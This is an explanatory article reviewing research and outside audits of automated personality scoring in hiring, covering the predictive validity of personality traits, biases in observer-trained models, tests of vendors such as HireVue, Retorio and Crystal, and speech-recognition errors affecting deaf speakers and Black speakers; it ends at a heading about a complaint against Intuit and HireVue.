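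Pictures also predicted the psychologists' ratings of conscientiousness surprisingly well. The psychologists could see the applicants and their rooms while listening to them describe how organised they were, so a neat shirt or a tidy shelf may have influenced the ratings. If so, the scores of a program that picks up the tidy shelf would match the ratings whether or not tidy shelves indicate conscientious people.

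In this comparison, two programs based on standard measurements of pitch, loudness and similar features had errors of 5.3 and 3.3. Giving everybody a 3 on the five-point scale can never produce an error above 4, so the first program must have had a fault in its fitting or scaling. Its result is therefore not evidence that such measurements are useless.

Zhang and colleagues tested the programs only against the psychologists' ratings. Those ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.42 for extraversion, 0.41 for conscientiousness, 0.25 for agreeableness and 0.22 for honesty-humility, or about 0.33 on average. If the best text program correlates with the ratings at 0.64 and is related to the self-reports only through those ratings, its correlation with the self-reports should be about 0.64 × 0.33, or 0.21. This would be two or three times the correlation Hickman and colleagues achieved, and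 nearly all of it would come from what people said.

### Language models as raters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can rate a transcript without training on labelled interviews if a developer describes the trait and asks for a score. *Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews?* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simulated interviews with 685 people. The models' personality ratings were about as valid as those of a program built for the task, and sometimes more so. Their explanations for the ratings resembled items on personality questionnaires.

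Zhang and colleagues' comparison seems to contradict this, but the two results can be reconciled. GPT-4 had a mean squared error of 0.638 and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.769, both about three times the error that guessing the average would probably give. But scoring everyone too high by the same amount raises the squared error without changing the correlation. A model that scored everyone exactly 0.7 points too high would have an error of 0.49 and a correlation of 1. This shift doesn't matter to an employer who only wants to rank candidates, and a developer can remove it by fitting the model to some human ratings. PersonalityLLM, the best text program in the comparison, is a language model that Zhang and several colleagues had trained on interviews in this way.

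*Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews?* also found that accuracy varied between traits, retest reliability was insufficient and some biases appeared. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and much stronger models have replaced it, so these tests are poor evidence of how accurate language models are now. A better model would still be limited by what the candidate chose to say.

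### The case for observers

Vendors have a reasonable argument for training their programs on observers' ratings. Applicants can claim to be organised on a questionnaire, whereas an interview asks them to describe what they did and lets observers judge for themselves. Hickman and colleagues note that interviews appear to be harder to fake than self-reports. Self-reports also describe a person's identity, while observers' ratings describe their reputation, which an employer may care about more. In a 2011 meta-analysis, In-Sue Oh and colleagues found that observers' ratings predicted job performance better than self-reports did.

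But that research relied largely on observers who knew the person, such as colleagues. Someone who has watched a stranger for seven minutes has much less to go on. Hickman and colleagues also point out that no one knows whether automated scores are as hard to fake. Longer answers raised the scores for both extraversion and conscientiousness in all their samples, so a candidate who learned this could just talk for longer. Many of the students already prepared their answers at length or re-recorded them, sometimes three or more times.

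Zhang and colleagues offer more direct evidence in favour of observers' ratings. The psychologists' trait ratings explained 18% to 27% of the variation in recruiters' judgements of the applicants' competencies and interview performance, while self-reports explained 3% to 11%. But the recruiters watched the same recordings as the psychologists. If an applicant's fluency or appearance impressed both groups, their ratings would agree even if the impression was wrong. The recruiters' scores for integrity, collegiality, social versatility, willingness to develop and overall performance also largely reduced to one common factor, which suggests that they reflected a general impression like the one in the ChaLearn labels.

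*Beyond traditional interviews* (2024), a study of 710 people in mock video interviews, likewise found that software scores explained much more of the variation in observers' reports of personality than in self-reports. Its researchers also recorded attractiveness, professional clothing and audio quality, which can affect observers' reports but are not part of personality.

A program trained on observers' ratings learns their prejudices as well as their insights. In the ChaLearn labels, 56% of women and 50% of men had above-average interview scores, as did 54% of white people and 44% of Black people. Women's chances of an above-average score were highest at ages 19 to 24 and declined with age, while men's rose. The winning program largely reproduced the pattern for men, but its predictions for women peaked a few years later than the workers' choices. Escalante and colleagues suggested that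 software that imitates biased assessors could help expose their bias, but an employer who uses it to choose candidates applies that bias to them.

Adding more raters does not solve the problem. If each rating is the sum of the true trait t, a prejudice b that all raters share and an individual error e, the average of k ratings is

t + b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ)/k.

As k grows, the individual errors shrink but the shared prejudice, b, stays the same size, just as Galton's composite portraits kept whatever the faces had in common. The average rating becomes more reliable, and a program can reproduce it more accurately. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas may be consistent across samples partly because of shared stereotypes about physical appearance.

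Better questions seem to help more. Zhang and colleagues had psychologists rate applicants' conscientiousness from their answers to two general questions, one about their strengths and weaknesses and one about how a best friend would describe them. Education accounted for nearly 5% of the variation in these ratings. It was almost unrelated to the applicants' own reports of conscientiousness, so the psychologists may have mistaken an educated manner for diligence. When the psychologists used the question about an untidy workspace instead, education accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

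Developers could also take their labels from outside the video, for example from coworkers who have known the candidate for years. These ratings would have their own biases, but a program could not match them just by copying the impression the candidate makes on camera. Neither Hickman and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues collected such ratings.

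## Do the scores predict performance at work?

Many employers won't mind what a score measures as long as high scorers do the job well. Vendors say their scores predict performance by measuring personality, and a score that works only this way cannot predict performance better than personality itself does. Decades of research with questionnaires give a fair idea of that limit.

### How well traits predict performance

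Barrick and Mount (1991), in *The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance*, pooled earlier studies from five groups of occupations. Conscientiousness correlated with better performance in all five groups, and other traits did so only in some. Extraversion, for example, correlated with better performance among managers and salespeople. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain revised estimates they had published a year earlier.

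| Trait | Barrick and Mount, uncorrected | Sackett and colleagues, general questionnaires | Sackett and colleagues, work-specific questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Extraversion | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Emotional stability | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Openness | -0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Barrick and Mount's figures here are plain averages, as listed in *Are We Getting Fooled Again?* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007), while Sackett and colleagues' figures include statistical corrections that raise them. For every trait, questionnaires that ask how people behave at work predict performance better than those that ask how they behave in general. Interview questions about work may likewise improve a score based on the answers, but it is hard to see how they would improve one based on the face.

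At a correlation of 0.21 between conscientiousness and job performance, someone of above-median conscientiousness has a 57% chance of being an above-median performer. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the correlation is 0.02 or lower in a tenth of settings and 0.40 or higher in another tenth.

### The disputed corrections

Observed correlations understate the link between a trait and performance, partly because supervisors' ratings are noisy. Sackett and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.60 for these ratings. Dividing an observed correlation by √0.60, or about 0.77, estimates what it would be if the ratings were perfectly reliable, so 0.15 becomes 0.19. Few psychologists object to this correction in principle, since employers care about how well people work rather than how supervisors rate them.

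The serious dispute is over range restriction. If a firm has hired people for their conscientiousness, its employees will all be fairly conscientious, and the trait will predict less among them than it would among applicants. Let U be the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the employees' scores. When the firm selected on the score itself, the corrected correlation is

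rU/√(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

With U at 1.5, an observed correlation of 0.15 becomes 0.22.

Most studies don't report both standard deviations, so researchers who pooled the studies took the average U from the few that did and applied it to the rest. Those few had generally tested applicants and then followed the ones who were hired. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whose employers had chosen them in some other way. Their scores should vary almost as much as applicants' scores, which puts U close to 1, so the usual correction was much too large.

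Sackett and colleagues dropped the correction wherever they had no sound basis for it. The standard summary, published by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter in 1998, had put conscientiousness at 0.31 and unstructured interviews at 0.38. The new estimates, which also draw on newer data, are 0.21 for conscientiousness and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, fell only from 0.51 to 0.42 and now rank first.

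In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied that range restriction can matter among existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but calculate that it matters only if the firm hired a tenth of its applicants or fewer and chose them by a method that correlated above 0.70 with the test under study. Few firms can have used a method so close to a conscientiousness questionnaire, so the lower estimates are more believable for personality. Even at the old correlation of 0.31, someone who scored above the median would have only a 60% chance of being an above-median performer.

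### Are personality tests worth using?

In *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (2007), Morgeson and his co-authors had already questioned whether employers should use these tests. The paper grew out of a panel of five former editors of the field's two main journals, who had together reviewed over 7,000 manuscripts. They met to discuss whether applicants fake their answers. Virtually all the studies showed that people can, but of 18 studies on whether faking makes the tests less valid, 8 found that it does and 10 found that it doesn't. The editors concluded that faking mattered less than how poorly the tests predict job performance.

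Michael Campion, one of the five, had collected 12 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies). The median correlation between personality measures and performance was 0.10 before corrections and 0.18 after them. Neal Schmitt pointed out that a 1965 review had found an average of 0.09 and advised employers against personality tests, whereas the tests came back into favour after a best figure of 0.13 was reported in 1991. The difference lay in the corrections. Some researchers had even corrected for errors in the personality tests themselves, which makes little sense for hiring, because an employer has to use the scores applicants get.

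Deniz Ones and colleagues answered that employers should use all five traits together. But in their own corrected figures, the five traits combined correlated with overall performance at 0.23, the same as conscientiousness alone. Robert Tett and Neil Christiansen objected that averaging across jobs hides the effects of traits, because a trait may help in one job and do harm in another, and the two results then cancel out. This is a better argument, and Barrick and Mount's findings on extraversion lend it some support. Morgeson and colleagues accepted that it might be right, provided that researchers say which traits should matter, and in which direction, before they look at the data, since otherwise they can always find some trait that happened to fit.

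The editors suggested looking for alternatives to self-reports rather than dismissing personality itself. Ratings by other people are the most promising alternative so far. They predict performance better than self-reports do, which led Oh, Wang and Mount (2011) to conclude in *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits* that traits matter more for performance than psychologists had believed. On this view, personality scores predict performance weakly partly because they come from self-report questionnaires.

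This has limited use for vendors who train software on strangers' ratings, because the observer is "someone who knows that person well", according to the University of Iowa (2013), where Mount worked.

### From a face to a trait to a job

When a score is related to performance only through a trait, the two correlations multiply. The estimates that Kachur and colleagues' network made from photographs correlated with traits at about 0.25. If the trait correlates with performance at 0.20, such a score correlates with performance at

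0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05.

A candidate with an above-median score has a 52% chance of being an above-median performer, compared with 50% for a candidate picked by coin toss. An employer who hired the top tenth of a large pool by this score would raise average performance by about 0.09 standard deviations. The employer would need records on more than 3,000 people to have a good chance of detecting the link.

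These figures may slightly understate how well the score predicts performance, because a questionnaire measures the trait imperfectly, which weakens both correlations. If a share q of the variation in questionnaire scores reflects the real trait, the correlation between the face score and performance becomes 0.05/q. That is 0.06 if q is 0.8, and only 0.10 even if q is 0.5. Using all five traits does not help much more. In the most optimistic estimate the editors discussed, the Big Five together might account for 15% of the variation in performance, a correlation of 0.39. A face score that correlated at 0.25 with the best combination of the five would still have a correlation of only about 0.10 with performance, or 53% on the above-median test.

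So if a vendor finds that scores from faces correlate with performance at 0.25, the scores probably measure something other than personality. It might be age, social class, good looks or practice at being interviewed. The employer needs to know which, because some of these are indefensible reasons to hire someone.

According to SIOP's *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, the conscientiousness scores from Hickman and colleagues' formulas correlated with school grades and with results on the SAT and ACT, the American college entrance tests. Conscientious students tend to get better grades, but questionnaires usually show little relation between conscientiousness and entrance test scores. The formulas gave credit for long answers and long words, so they may have measured verbal ability as well as conscientiousness.

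### Scores compared with performance at work

The largest direct test of automated interview scores is *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024). Four of its five authors worked for HireVue, which sells such scores, and the fifth was at Utah State University. Their software scores only the transcript. They left out tone of voice and facial expression, citing evidence that nonverbal measurements can widen the differences between groups and that some face software works less well on darker skin.

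The software scores 15 competencies, clusters of skills and habits that matter at work. Some resemble traits, as dependability resembles conscientiousness, but others, such as problem solving, do not. Thirty trained people each rated almost 2,500 recorded answers from real applicants, and the software learned to predict their ratings from the words in the answers. Its scores correlated with the ratings at 0.66 on average. When applicants answered questions on the same competency again, about six weeks later on average, their two scores correlated at 0.72. Both correlations are much higher than those for the personality formulas in mock interviews.

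Liff and colleagues then compared the scores with performance in five organisations. In a healthcare company's call centre, 259 employees took the interview, and customers rated their service. In a manufacturing firm, applicants for maintenance jobs answered a question about safety, and three months later supervisors rated those who got the job. The correlations in the five samples ranged from 0.20 to 0.27 and averaged 0.24 across 1,124 people. Someone with an above-median score therefore had about a 58% chance of being an above-median performer.

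This is a respectable result. It has not been corrected upwards, so it should be compared with the uncorrected figures of 0.13 for conscientiousness and 0.32, the average for structured interviews scored by people. Nobody scored the same interviews by hand in the five organisations, so we don't know whether human raters would have done better there. HireVue supplied all the data, did not register its analyses in advance and has an interest in the outcome. The five samples are a good start, but an independent team should repeat the test.

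It is less clear what the 0.24 reflects. Scores for different competencies correlated at 0.58 on average, and the communication score correlated with the others at 0.74. The scores may predict performance largely because they capture a general ability to give clear, relevant answers, which is a large part of call-centre work. That ability is a good reason to hire someone for that work, but it is not a personality trait and does not depend on the face or the sound of the voice.

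Stevenor and colleagues (2024) tested personality scores specifically. They trained their models on the words of answers and interviewers' ratings from low-stakes interviews, then applied them to 107 real applicants. The scores agreed more closely with interviewers' ratings than with what the applicants or their referees reported. Scores for every trait except emotional stability also rose steeply with the number of words the applicant spoke, even though the models used a language network meant to capture meaning.

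Supervisors later rated the performance of 25 people. The correlations with the personality scores were weak to moderate, and none was statistically significant. With 25 people, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be significant, and an observed correlation of 0.20 would be compatible with true values from -0.21 to 0.55. The sample is therefore too small to distinguish a useless score from one as good as HireVue's. A study would need about 135 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24.

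Other studies with supervisors' ratings also relied on what people said. *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, which Amazon published, describes software that scores the language of spoken answers in a simulated work task. Its scores correlated at 0.17 to 0.25 with supervisors' ratings of current employees, and explained 2.8% more of the variation than the existing tests did. Anna Heimann and colleagues (2021) had pairs of trained interviewers rate the personality of 203 working adults in Switzerland from accounts of how they had behaved at work. These ratings helped predict performance beyond self-reports and a verbal ability test. The interviewers could see and hear the participants, but they also learned a great deal from the content of the answers.

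Sylvara, Wang and colleagues adapted that interview for a chatbot in *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, and 130 students and 88 working adults typed their answers. Scores from the text helped predict how often people did helpful things outside their formal duties, again beyond what self-reports of personality predicted. But the participants reported this behaviour themselves, which is weaker evidence than a supervisor's rating. People also wrote much less to the chatbot than they said to human interviewers, so the software had less to score.

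### Passing the interview and doing the job

Scores from faces and voices have done best at predicting who passes an interview. *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal, 2020) describes models of three "social skills" (positive emotion, confidence and engagement) built for Aspiring Minds, a company that sells hiring tests. The models used facial movements and the sound of the voice, but not the content of the answers. Recruiters, trainers and work psychologists supplied the labels by rating 5,845 videos of 810 jobseekers, mainly from India, Britain and the United States.

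The researchers then scored applicants for engineering jobs at three companies in India and China. Without seeing the scores, staff at two of the companies interviewed the applicants separately, and staff at the third rated the same videos. The correlations between the scores and the outcomes ranged from 0.12 to 0.52, and all but one were statistically significant. A smile and a confident tone therefore seem to help people get engineering jobs.

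A score that predicts interviewers' verdicts may predict job performance only weakly. Suppose the score correlates with the verdicts at 0.50, and the verdicts correlate with performance at 0.19, as is typical for unstructured interviews. If the score is related to performance only through the verdicts, it will correlate with performance at 0.50 × 0.19, or about 0.10. With structured interviews, whose verdicts correlate with performance at 0.42, the result would be 0.21. Both results assume that the part of the verdict the score predicts is as informative as the rest. For an engineer it is probably less informative, because the useful part of the interview is likely to be what she says about engineering. A firm that already holds interviews would also learn little from a program that predicts its interviewers' opinions, although the program might save them some time.

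The best argument that the scores predict performance is that a manner that impresses interviewers may also help in the job. Singhania and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Timothy DeGroot and Stephan Motowidlo as evidence that smiling, gaze and body movement in interviews predict performance at work. This is plausible for sales, where customers also respond to a smile. But in most such studies "performance" means a supervisor's rating, and supervisors can be charmed just as interviewers can. Sales figures or error rates would be a better test. The pay differences in the Photo Big 5 study raise the same doubt, since employers may pay more to people whose looks they like.

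Singhania and colleagues left comparing the scores with job performance for future work. Liff and colleagues say that before anyone uses facial and vocal measurements to select people, there should be substantial evidence for them, including evidence that they improve on predictions from applicants' words alone. An employer could test this by scoring applicants once from the transcript alone and once with face and voice included, then checking which score better predicted the performance of those it hired. If face and voice explained an extra 1% of the variation in performance, the employer would need data on more than 700 new employees to have a good chance of detecting it.

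## Commercial tools and what outside tests found

In HireVue's own study, its transcript scores predicted job performance reasonably well. The company also used to score candidates' faces, but stopped after finding that this added little. Few of its competitors have published such a comparison. Most of what outsiders know about their products comes from journalists and academics who opened accounts, changed one detail of an application at a time and checked how the scores changed.

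### HireVue drops the face

HireVue started in Utah in 2004 and at first sent candidates webcams so that employers could watch their recorded answers. In 2013 it began judging the recordings with software. The linguistics blog Language Log attacked the product in *Lombroso and Lavater, reborn as fake AI*, which quotes a Washington Post report from October 2019. By then more than 100 employers used the system, including Hilton, Unilever and Goldman Sachs, and it had analysed more than a million jobseekers. It ranked them by an "employability" score based on facial movements, choice of words and tone of voice. The Post also reported that facial movements could make up 29% of a score.

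Language Log complained that HireVue kept its methods secret and offered no evidence for them, and concluded that the methods probably predicted nothing. The complaint was fair, but the conclusion went too far, since a secret method may still work. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission. It alleged that HireVue's collection of biometric data harmed jobseekers and that its software was biased by sex, race, sexual orientation and neurological differences. The commission had taken no public action by the time HireVue changed its practices.

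HireVue removed facial analysis from new assessments in early 2020 and announced the change in January 2021, after what Fortune (2021) calls "heated criticism" of the science and the potential for bias. The company maintained that the analysis had caused no bias. Kevin Parker, then its chief executive, said facial analysis "wasn't worth the concern". HireVue said it had contributed about 0.25% of the assessments' predictive power for most jobs, and about 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact.

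A face can supply 29% of a score and still add almost nothing to its accuracy, if it mostly repeats what the words convey. Suppose that the words correlate with job performance at w, the face correlates with it at f, and the two correlate with each other at c. Adding the face to the words then explains an extra share

(f − cw)²/(1 − c²)

of the variation in performance. With w at 0.24, f at 0.12 and c at 0.4, the extra share is 0.07%, and the combined correlation rises from 0.240 to 0.241. A vendor who tested only the face would find a correlation of 0.12 and might think it worth selling.

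HireVue's figures are hard to check, and the company had a reason to make the loss look small once it had decided to drop the feature. But the figures fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that pictures and sound added almost nothing to the words.

*HireVue's Assessment Science* (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021) describes what the company scored after the change. Interview scores come from the transcript alone, and candidates usually answer one question for each competency. The Big Five scores come from games and correlate with ordinary personality questionnaires at 0.52 to 0.72, far higher than anything researchers have obtained from faces or voices. The paper also reports correlations of 0.25 to 0.49 between interview scores and job-related outcomes, which look optimistic compared with the average of 0.24 in the company's later study. HireVue says it still scores only the transcript.

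### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

Retorio, a start-up in Munich, said its software analysed voice, language, gestures and facial expressions to produce a personality profile. Reporters at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, tested it with several hundred video clips and published the results in February 2021. The broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes the two designs they used. In the first, an actress answered the interview questions in a series of outfits, keeping her words and manner the same. In the second, video producers digitally altered recordings of a varied group of people, changing one thing in each version.

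The second design is stronger because altering a recording leaves the smiles and words unchanged, while even a good actress may smile a little more in one take than in another. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports which way the main shifts went.

| Person in the video | Change | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| White actress | Glasses | Less conscientious |
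| White actress | Headscarf | Much less neurotic |
| Black woman | Darker picture | Less agreeable, more neurotic |
| Asian man | Bookshelf or art in the background | Much more conscientious, much less neurotic |

Changing the sound of the videos had little effect, so the picture seems to have mattered much more than the voice, although Retorio advertised both.

Retorio replied that an ordinary job interview also takes such factors into account. Human interviewers probably are influenced by a candidate's background on screen. In a 2023 experiment at Durham University, people rated faces on a video call as more trustworthy and competent in front of a bookcase or plants. But the reply is hard to reconcile with Retorio's *Template external applicant*, a letter for employers to send to applicants, in which the company promises an "unbiased assessment" and compares the software to a colleague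 who is not influenced by gender, skin colour or dialect.

Another letter, Retorio's *Template interal Employees*, tells a client's staff that the software lets the firm see applicants "through the eyes of several 1000 recruiters". If recruiters supplied the training labels, the program learned to predict apparent personality and would also have learned the recruiters' liking for bookshelves. Retorio's hiring page says the results include only factors within the applicant's control. Applicants can arguably control whether they appear with glasses or a bookshelf, but many women regard a headscarf as a religious duty, and an applicant in a dark rented room may have little control over the light.

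In MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here’s what we found*, Retorio's co-founder Christoph Hohenberger says that he does not know the details of the broadcaster's method, and that the software assists people and is "not an automatic filter". Using it this way makes a misleading score less harmful, but a recruiter can discount such a score only if she knows what affected it. She sees one score for each candidate and can't tell how it would have differed if the candidate had sat in front of a plain wall.

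Mark Gray, who used Retorio to hire staff in Denmark, makes a better point in the same article. He treats the score as one piece of information among many and asks whether people are any better at judging character. The broadcaster's test didn't compare the two, because nobody showed the altered clips to human interviewers.

### An interview in German

For the same article, the journalist Hilke Schellmann and a colleague advertised a fictitious job for an office administrator and researcher on two platforms. MyInterview scored the Big Five from recorded video answers and calculated how well each candidate matched the employer's ideal. Curious Thing interviewed candidates by telephone and scored their English and qualities such as humility and resilience. The reporters specified the traits they wanted on each platform, and Schellmann applied.

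Curious Thing gave Schellmann 8.5 out of 9 for English after a normal interview. She then answered the same questions by reading aloud the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics, and got 6 out of 9 both times she tried it. Rhea and colleagues, who include Schellmann, report that the software also gave an English score to a candidate who spoke only Chinese.

MyInterview's software transcribed Schellmann's German as English nonsense, beginning "So humidity is desk a beat-up". It still produced a personality profile and rated her a 73% match for the job. That score put her in the top half of the applicants the reporters had recruited.

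Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, said the software had inferred the German speaker's personality traits from her voice, not from the content of her answers. If so, the result is less absurd than it looks, because tone carries over between languages and a program that could infer personality from it should be able to score someone speaking German. But the whole profile would then depend on tone, and Fred Oswald, a work psychologist at Rice University, told MIT Technology Review that employers "really can't use intonation as data for hiring". The research on pitch supports him, especially for conscientiousness, a trait related to "attention to detail", which was one of the qualities the reporters had asked for.

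No such explanation could justify the English score. Han Xu, Curious Thing's co-founder, said that nobody had tested the system in German before and called the result "an extremely valuable data point". A simple check would have prevented that score. According to Leutner and colleagues, HireVue's software withholds the score and flags the need for a manual review when its confidence in the transcript is very low, for example because the candidate is speaking an unexpected language.

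### A demonstration from Cambridge

Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, dispute the claim that software can remove race and gender from hiring. To illustrate the problem, they worked with six Cambridge computer science students to build the Personality Machine, a website that computes Big Five scores from a picture of the user's face. Changes in expression, clothing, lighting and background can give "radically different" readings, according to the University of Cambridge's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue*. Drage says in Vallance's BBC report, *AI tools fail to reduce recruitment bias*, that adjusting the picture's contrast, brightness or saturation is enough to change the score.

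Euan Ong, one of the students, explained that such programs often pick up accidental links between personality and image properties such as brightness. For example, if the more conscientious people in a training set took more care over the lighting, the program would rate a user who turned up the brightness as more conscientious.

Ong called the site a "toy version" of the models that the team believed companies were using. It did not test any commercial product, and a company could reply that its software corrects for brightness. The demonstration is most useful as a list of changes to try on a real product. The Bavarian reporters had already found that two of them, lighting and background, affected Retorio's scores.

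### One person, two documents

The most thorough outside test was of Crystal and Humantic AI. Both products work from CVs and online profiles, so the results concern their reliability and don't show how well personality can be inferred from faces or voices. Rhea and colleagues recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University and spent about $3,000 on subscriptions. Between November 2020 and September 2021, they gave the products pairs of inputs that should have produced the same scores. They required a correlation of at least 0.90 between the paired scores, the bare minimum for decisions about individuals according to a standard textbook.

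| What differed between the two inputs | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only the date of scoring, a month apart | Identical scores | 0.96 or higher |
| File format of the CV | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 or higher |
| A CV in one case, a LinkedIn profile in the other | 0.23 to 0.53 | -0.31 to 0.30 |
| The LinkedIn profile, seven to ten months apart | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Each range covers all the traits that the product scores. Both companies let employers rank some applicants by CV and others by LinkedIn profile in the same list. With Crystal's correlations, someone who scores above the median on their CV has only about a 57% to 68% chance of scoring above it on their LinkedIn profile. Humantic AI's figures in that row come from the 27 students whose CVs did not mention LinkedIn, which is too few to distinguish any of the correlations from zero.

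Some of Crystal's scores changed with the file format, which should matter least of all. When the researchers submitted the same CVs as PDFs instead of plain text, the score for steadiness doubled from about 30 to about 60 for two students and roughly halved for two others.

When Humantic AI processed a document containing both an email address and a link to a LinkedIn profile, it linked the two. A page that was blank except for that email address then received the same personality profile as the original document. In one case, the software wrongly linked a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the student had named as a reference.

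The correlations might be somewhat higher elsewhere, for two reasons. Graduate students in computing have similar CVs, and correlations shrink when people differ little from one another. People also update their LinkedIn profiles over ten months, though their personalities rarely change much in that time. Neither reason explains an effect of file format. Employers also often have to choose among applicants who are just as similar.

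Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined in order to stay independent, and so gave up possible access to the company's data and models.

More recent hiring software has similar faults. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports that in early 2026, investigators had ten fictitious candidates with identical CVs each apply for one of ten identical jobs. They used two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, which score how well a CV matches a job. The identical CVs got different scores on both platforms, and on Talenteria the gaps were large enough to mean the difference between an interview and a rejection.

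### What a changed score proves

Most of these tests change something that has no bearing on the candidate's personality. If the score moves, it is partly measuring that other thing. The damage depends on how far the score moves and how much candidates differ in that respect. Suppose that half the candidates sit in front of a bookshelf, and that this raises their scores by d standard deviations, measured among people with the same background. If bookshelves have nothing to do with personality, they account for a share

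d²/(4 + d²)

of the variation in scores. When d is 1, the share is a fifth. A score that would otherwise correlate with job performance at 0.25 would then correlate with it at 0.22, so an unstable score can still contain most of the information it started with. The individual candidate has more reason to object. By moving her desk in front of a bookshelf, an average candidate would overtake a third of the people sitting in front of plain walls.

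The published accounts of the video tests do not include an estimate of d for candidates in general. The bookshelf result in Inverse concerns one man, although the headline is that a bookshelf "makes you more hirable". That may not be true of other candidates, since with Crystal's file formats the same change helped some students and hurt others. Reporters who try many changes will also tend to publish the most striking ones.

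Rhea and colleagues note that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient, so a product could pass all of these tests and still be worthless. Crystal gave the same CV identical scores a month apart, and Curious Thing twice gave somebody speaking German 6 out of 9 for English. A vendor could make its scores steadier by blurring every background and standardising the brightness, but this would not show that the scores measured conscientiousness.

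### Who still scores faces and voices

Some well-known vendors, including HireVue, now score only words. TestGorilla, a Dutch company, says it scores candidates' video answers "based solely on what they say". Its customers can read the transcript, see an explanation of each rating and override the rating.

Retorio has changed its main business to coaching. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a platform on which employees practise sales, service and leadership conversations with an AI coach. The company has also had a page offering video interviews for hiring, so it may still be in that market.

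PMaps, an Indian company, is the clearest current example of a vendor that offers employers personality scores based on candidates' faces and voices. Employers anywhere can buy such software online, so candidates may encounter it outside the vendor's home country.

There seems to be no reliable count of these products or of the employers who use them in each country. In 2022 the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, the British professional body for human resources, told the BBC that only 8% of employers used AI to select candidates. That figure does not separate face and voice scoring from CV software. The institute's adviser Hayfa Mohdzaini said software for analysing candidates' voices and body language was still "in its infancy".

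## Unequal errors and the law

An applicant who loses points because her room is dark can improve the lighting, but one who loses them because one side of her face does not move, or because the software cannot process her accent, will lose them again at every employer that uses the product. Discrimination law has dealt with unequal tests for decades, and some legislators have added rules for recorded interviews and for software that infers emotions, though a tool could comply with several of these rules without measuring anything.

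### Faces and accents the software misreads

In a 2018 meta-analysis, Dominic Trevisan and colleagues found that autistic people make facial expressions less often and for less time than other people. A program that has learned to associate frequent smiling with extraversion will tend to rate them as less extraverted, whatever their personalities. Noah Sasson and colleagues (2017) found that people formed worse first impressions of autistic adults than of other adults after seeing or hearing them, but not after reading only a transcript. If the same is true of job interviews, software trained on viewers' ratings will learn to rate autistic candidates lower, while software that scores only the words may avoid much of this bias.

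Facial paralysis causes a more mechanical error. A stroke often weakens the lower part of the face on one side, so only one corner of the mouth rises in a smile. A program might score smiles by averaging the two corners, with candidates averaging 2 on its scale and a standard deviation of 0.8. After such a stroke, a woman whose smile was average would score 1, lower than about 89% of candidates. No vendor seems to have published how far its scores shift for people with facial paralysis.

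Dropping the face does not solve the problem for everyone, because a program that scores words first has to recognise them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, cites some stark figures in a *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025). In one recent study, several speech-recognition systems did ten times worse with deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers than with others, and got every other word wrong on average. If a system gets a share e of the words wrong, and the errors are independent, a phrase of n words survives intact with probability

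(1 − e)ⁿ.

When half the words are wrong, a two-word phrase is entirely correct 25% of the time and a five-word phrase 3% of the time. When one word in twenty is wrong, the figures are 90% and 77%. Real errors come in clusters, so long phrases are correct somewhat more often than this, but with half the words wrong, a scoring program would still be working from a badly garbled answer.

Differences in error rates between accents and dialects are smaller but affect many more people. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five leading American speech recognition systems and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved since then, but an employer still needs the error rate for each group, because the overall rate can be low even when the rate for a small group is high.

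### Are human interviewers worse?

Vendors can fairly ask whether people would do better. Lincoln Quillian and colleagues (2017) pooled American field experiments in which equally qualified applicants differed by race, and found that white applicants received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants. A program applies the same formula to everybody, and fatigue does not affect it. An auditor can also test it on a thousand altered recordings, which nobody can do with an interviewer, and the developer can then remove a measurement that harms one group.

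A program trained on prejudiced ratings will be consistently prejudiced, and its mistakes about an applicant will recur at each firm that uses it. Suppose a good candidate applies to ten firms, and each firm's interviewer has a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the interviewers err independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. If all ten firms use the same program with the same cut-off, and it also has a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting her, the chance that all ten reject her is 60%. Interviewers share some prejudices, so the real difference is smaller.

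Software could still be the fairer choice for a particular employer. To find out, the employer would have to have both people and the program judge the same applicants, then compare the gaps between groups in each set of judgments with any gaps in later job performance.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

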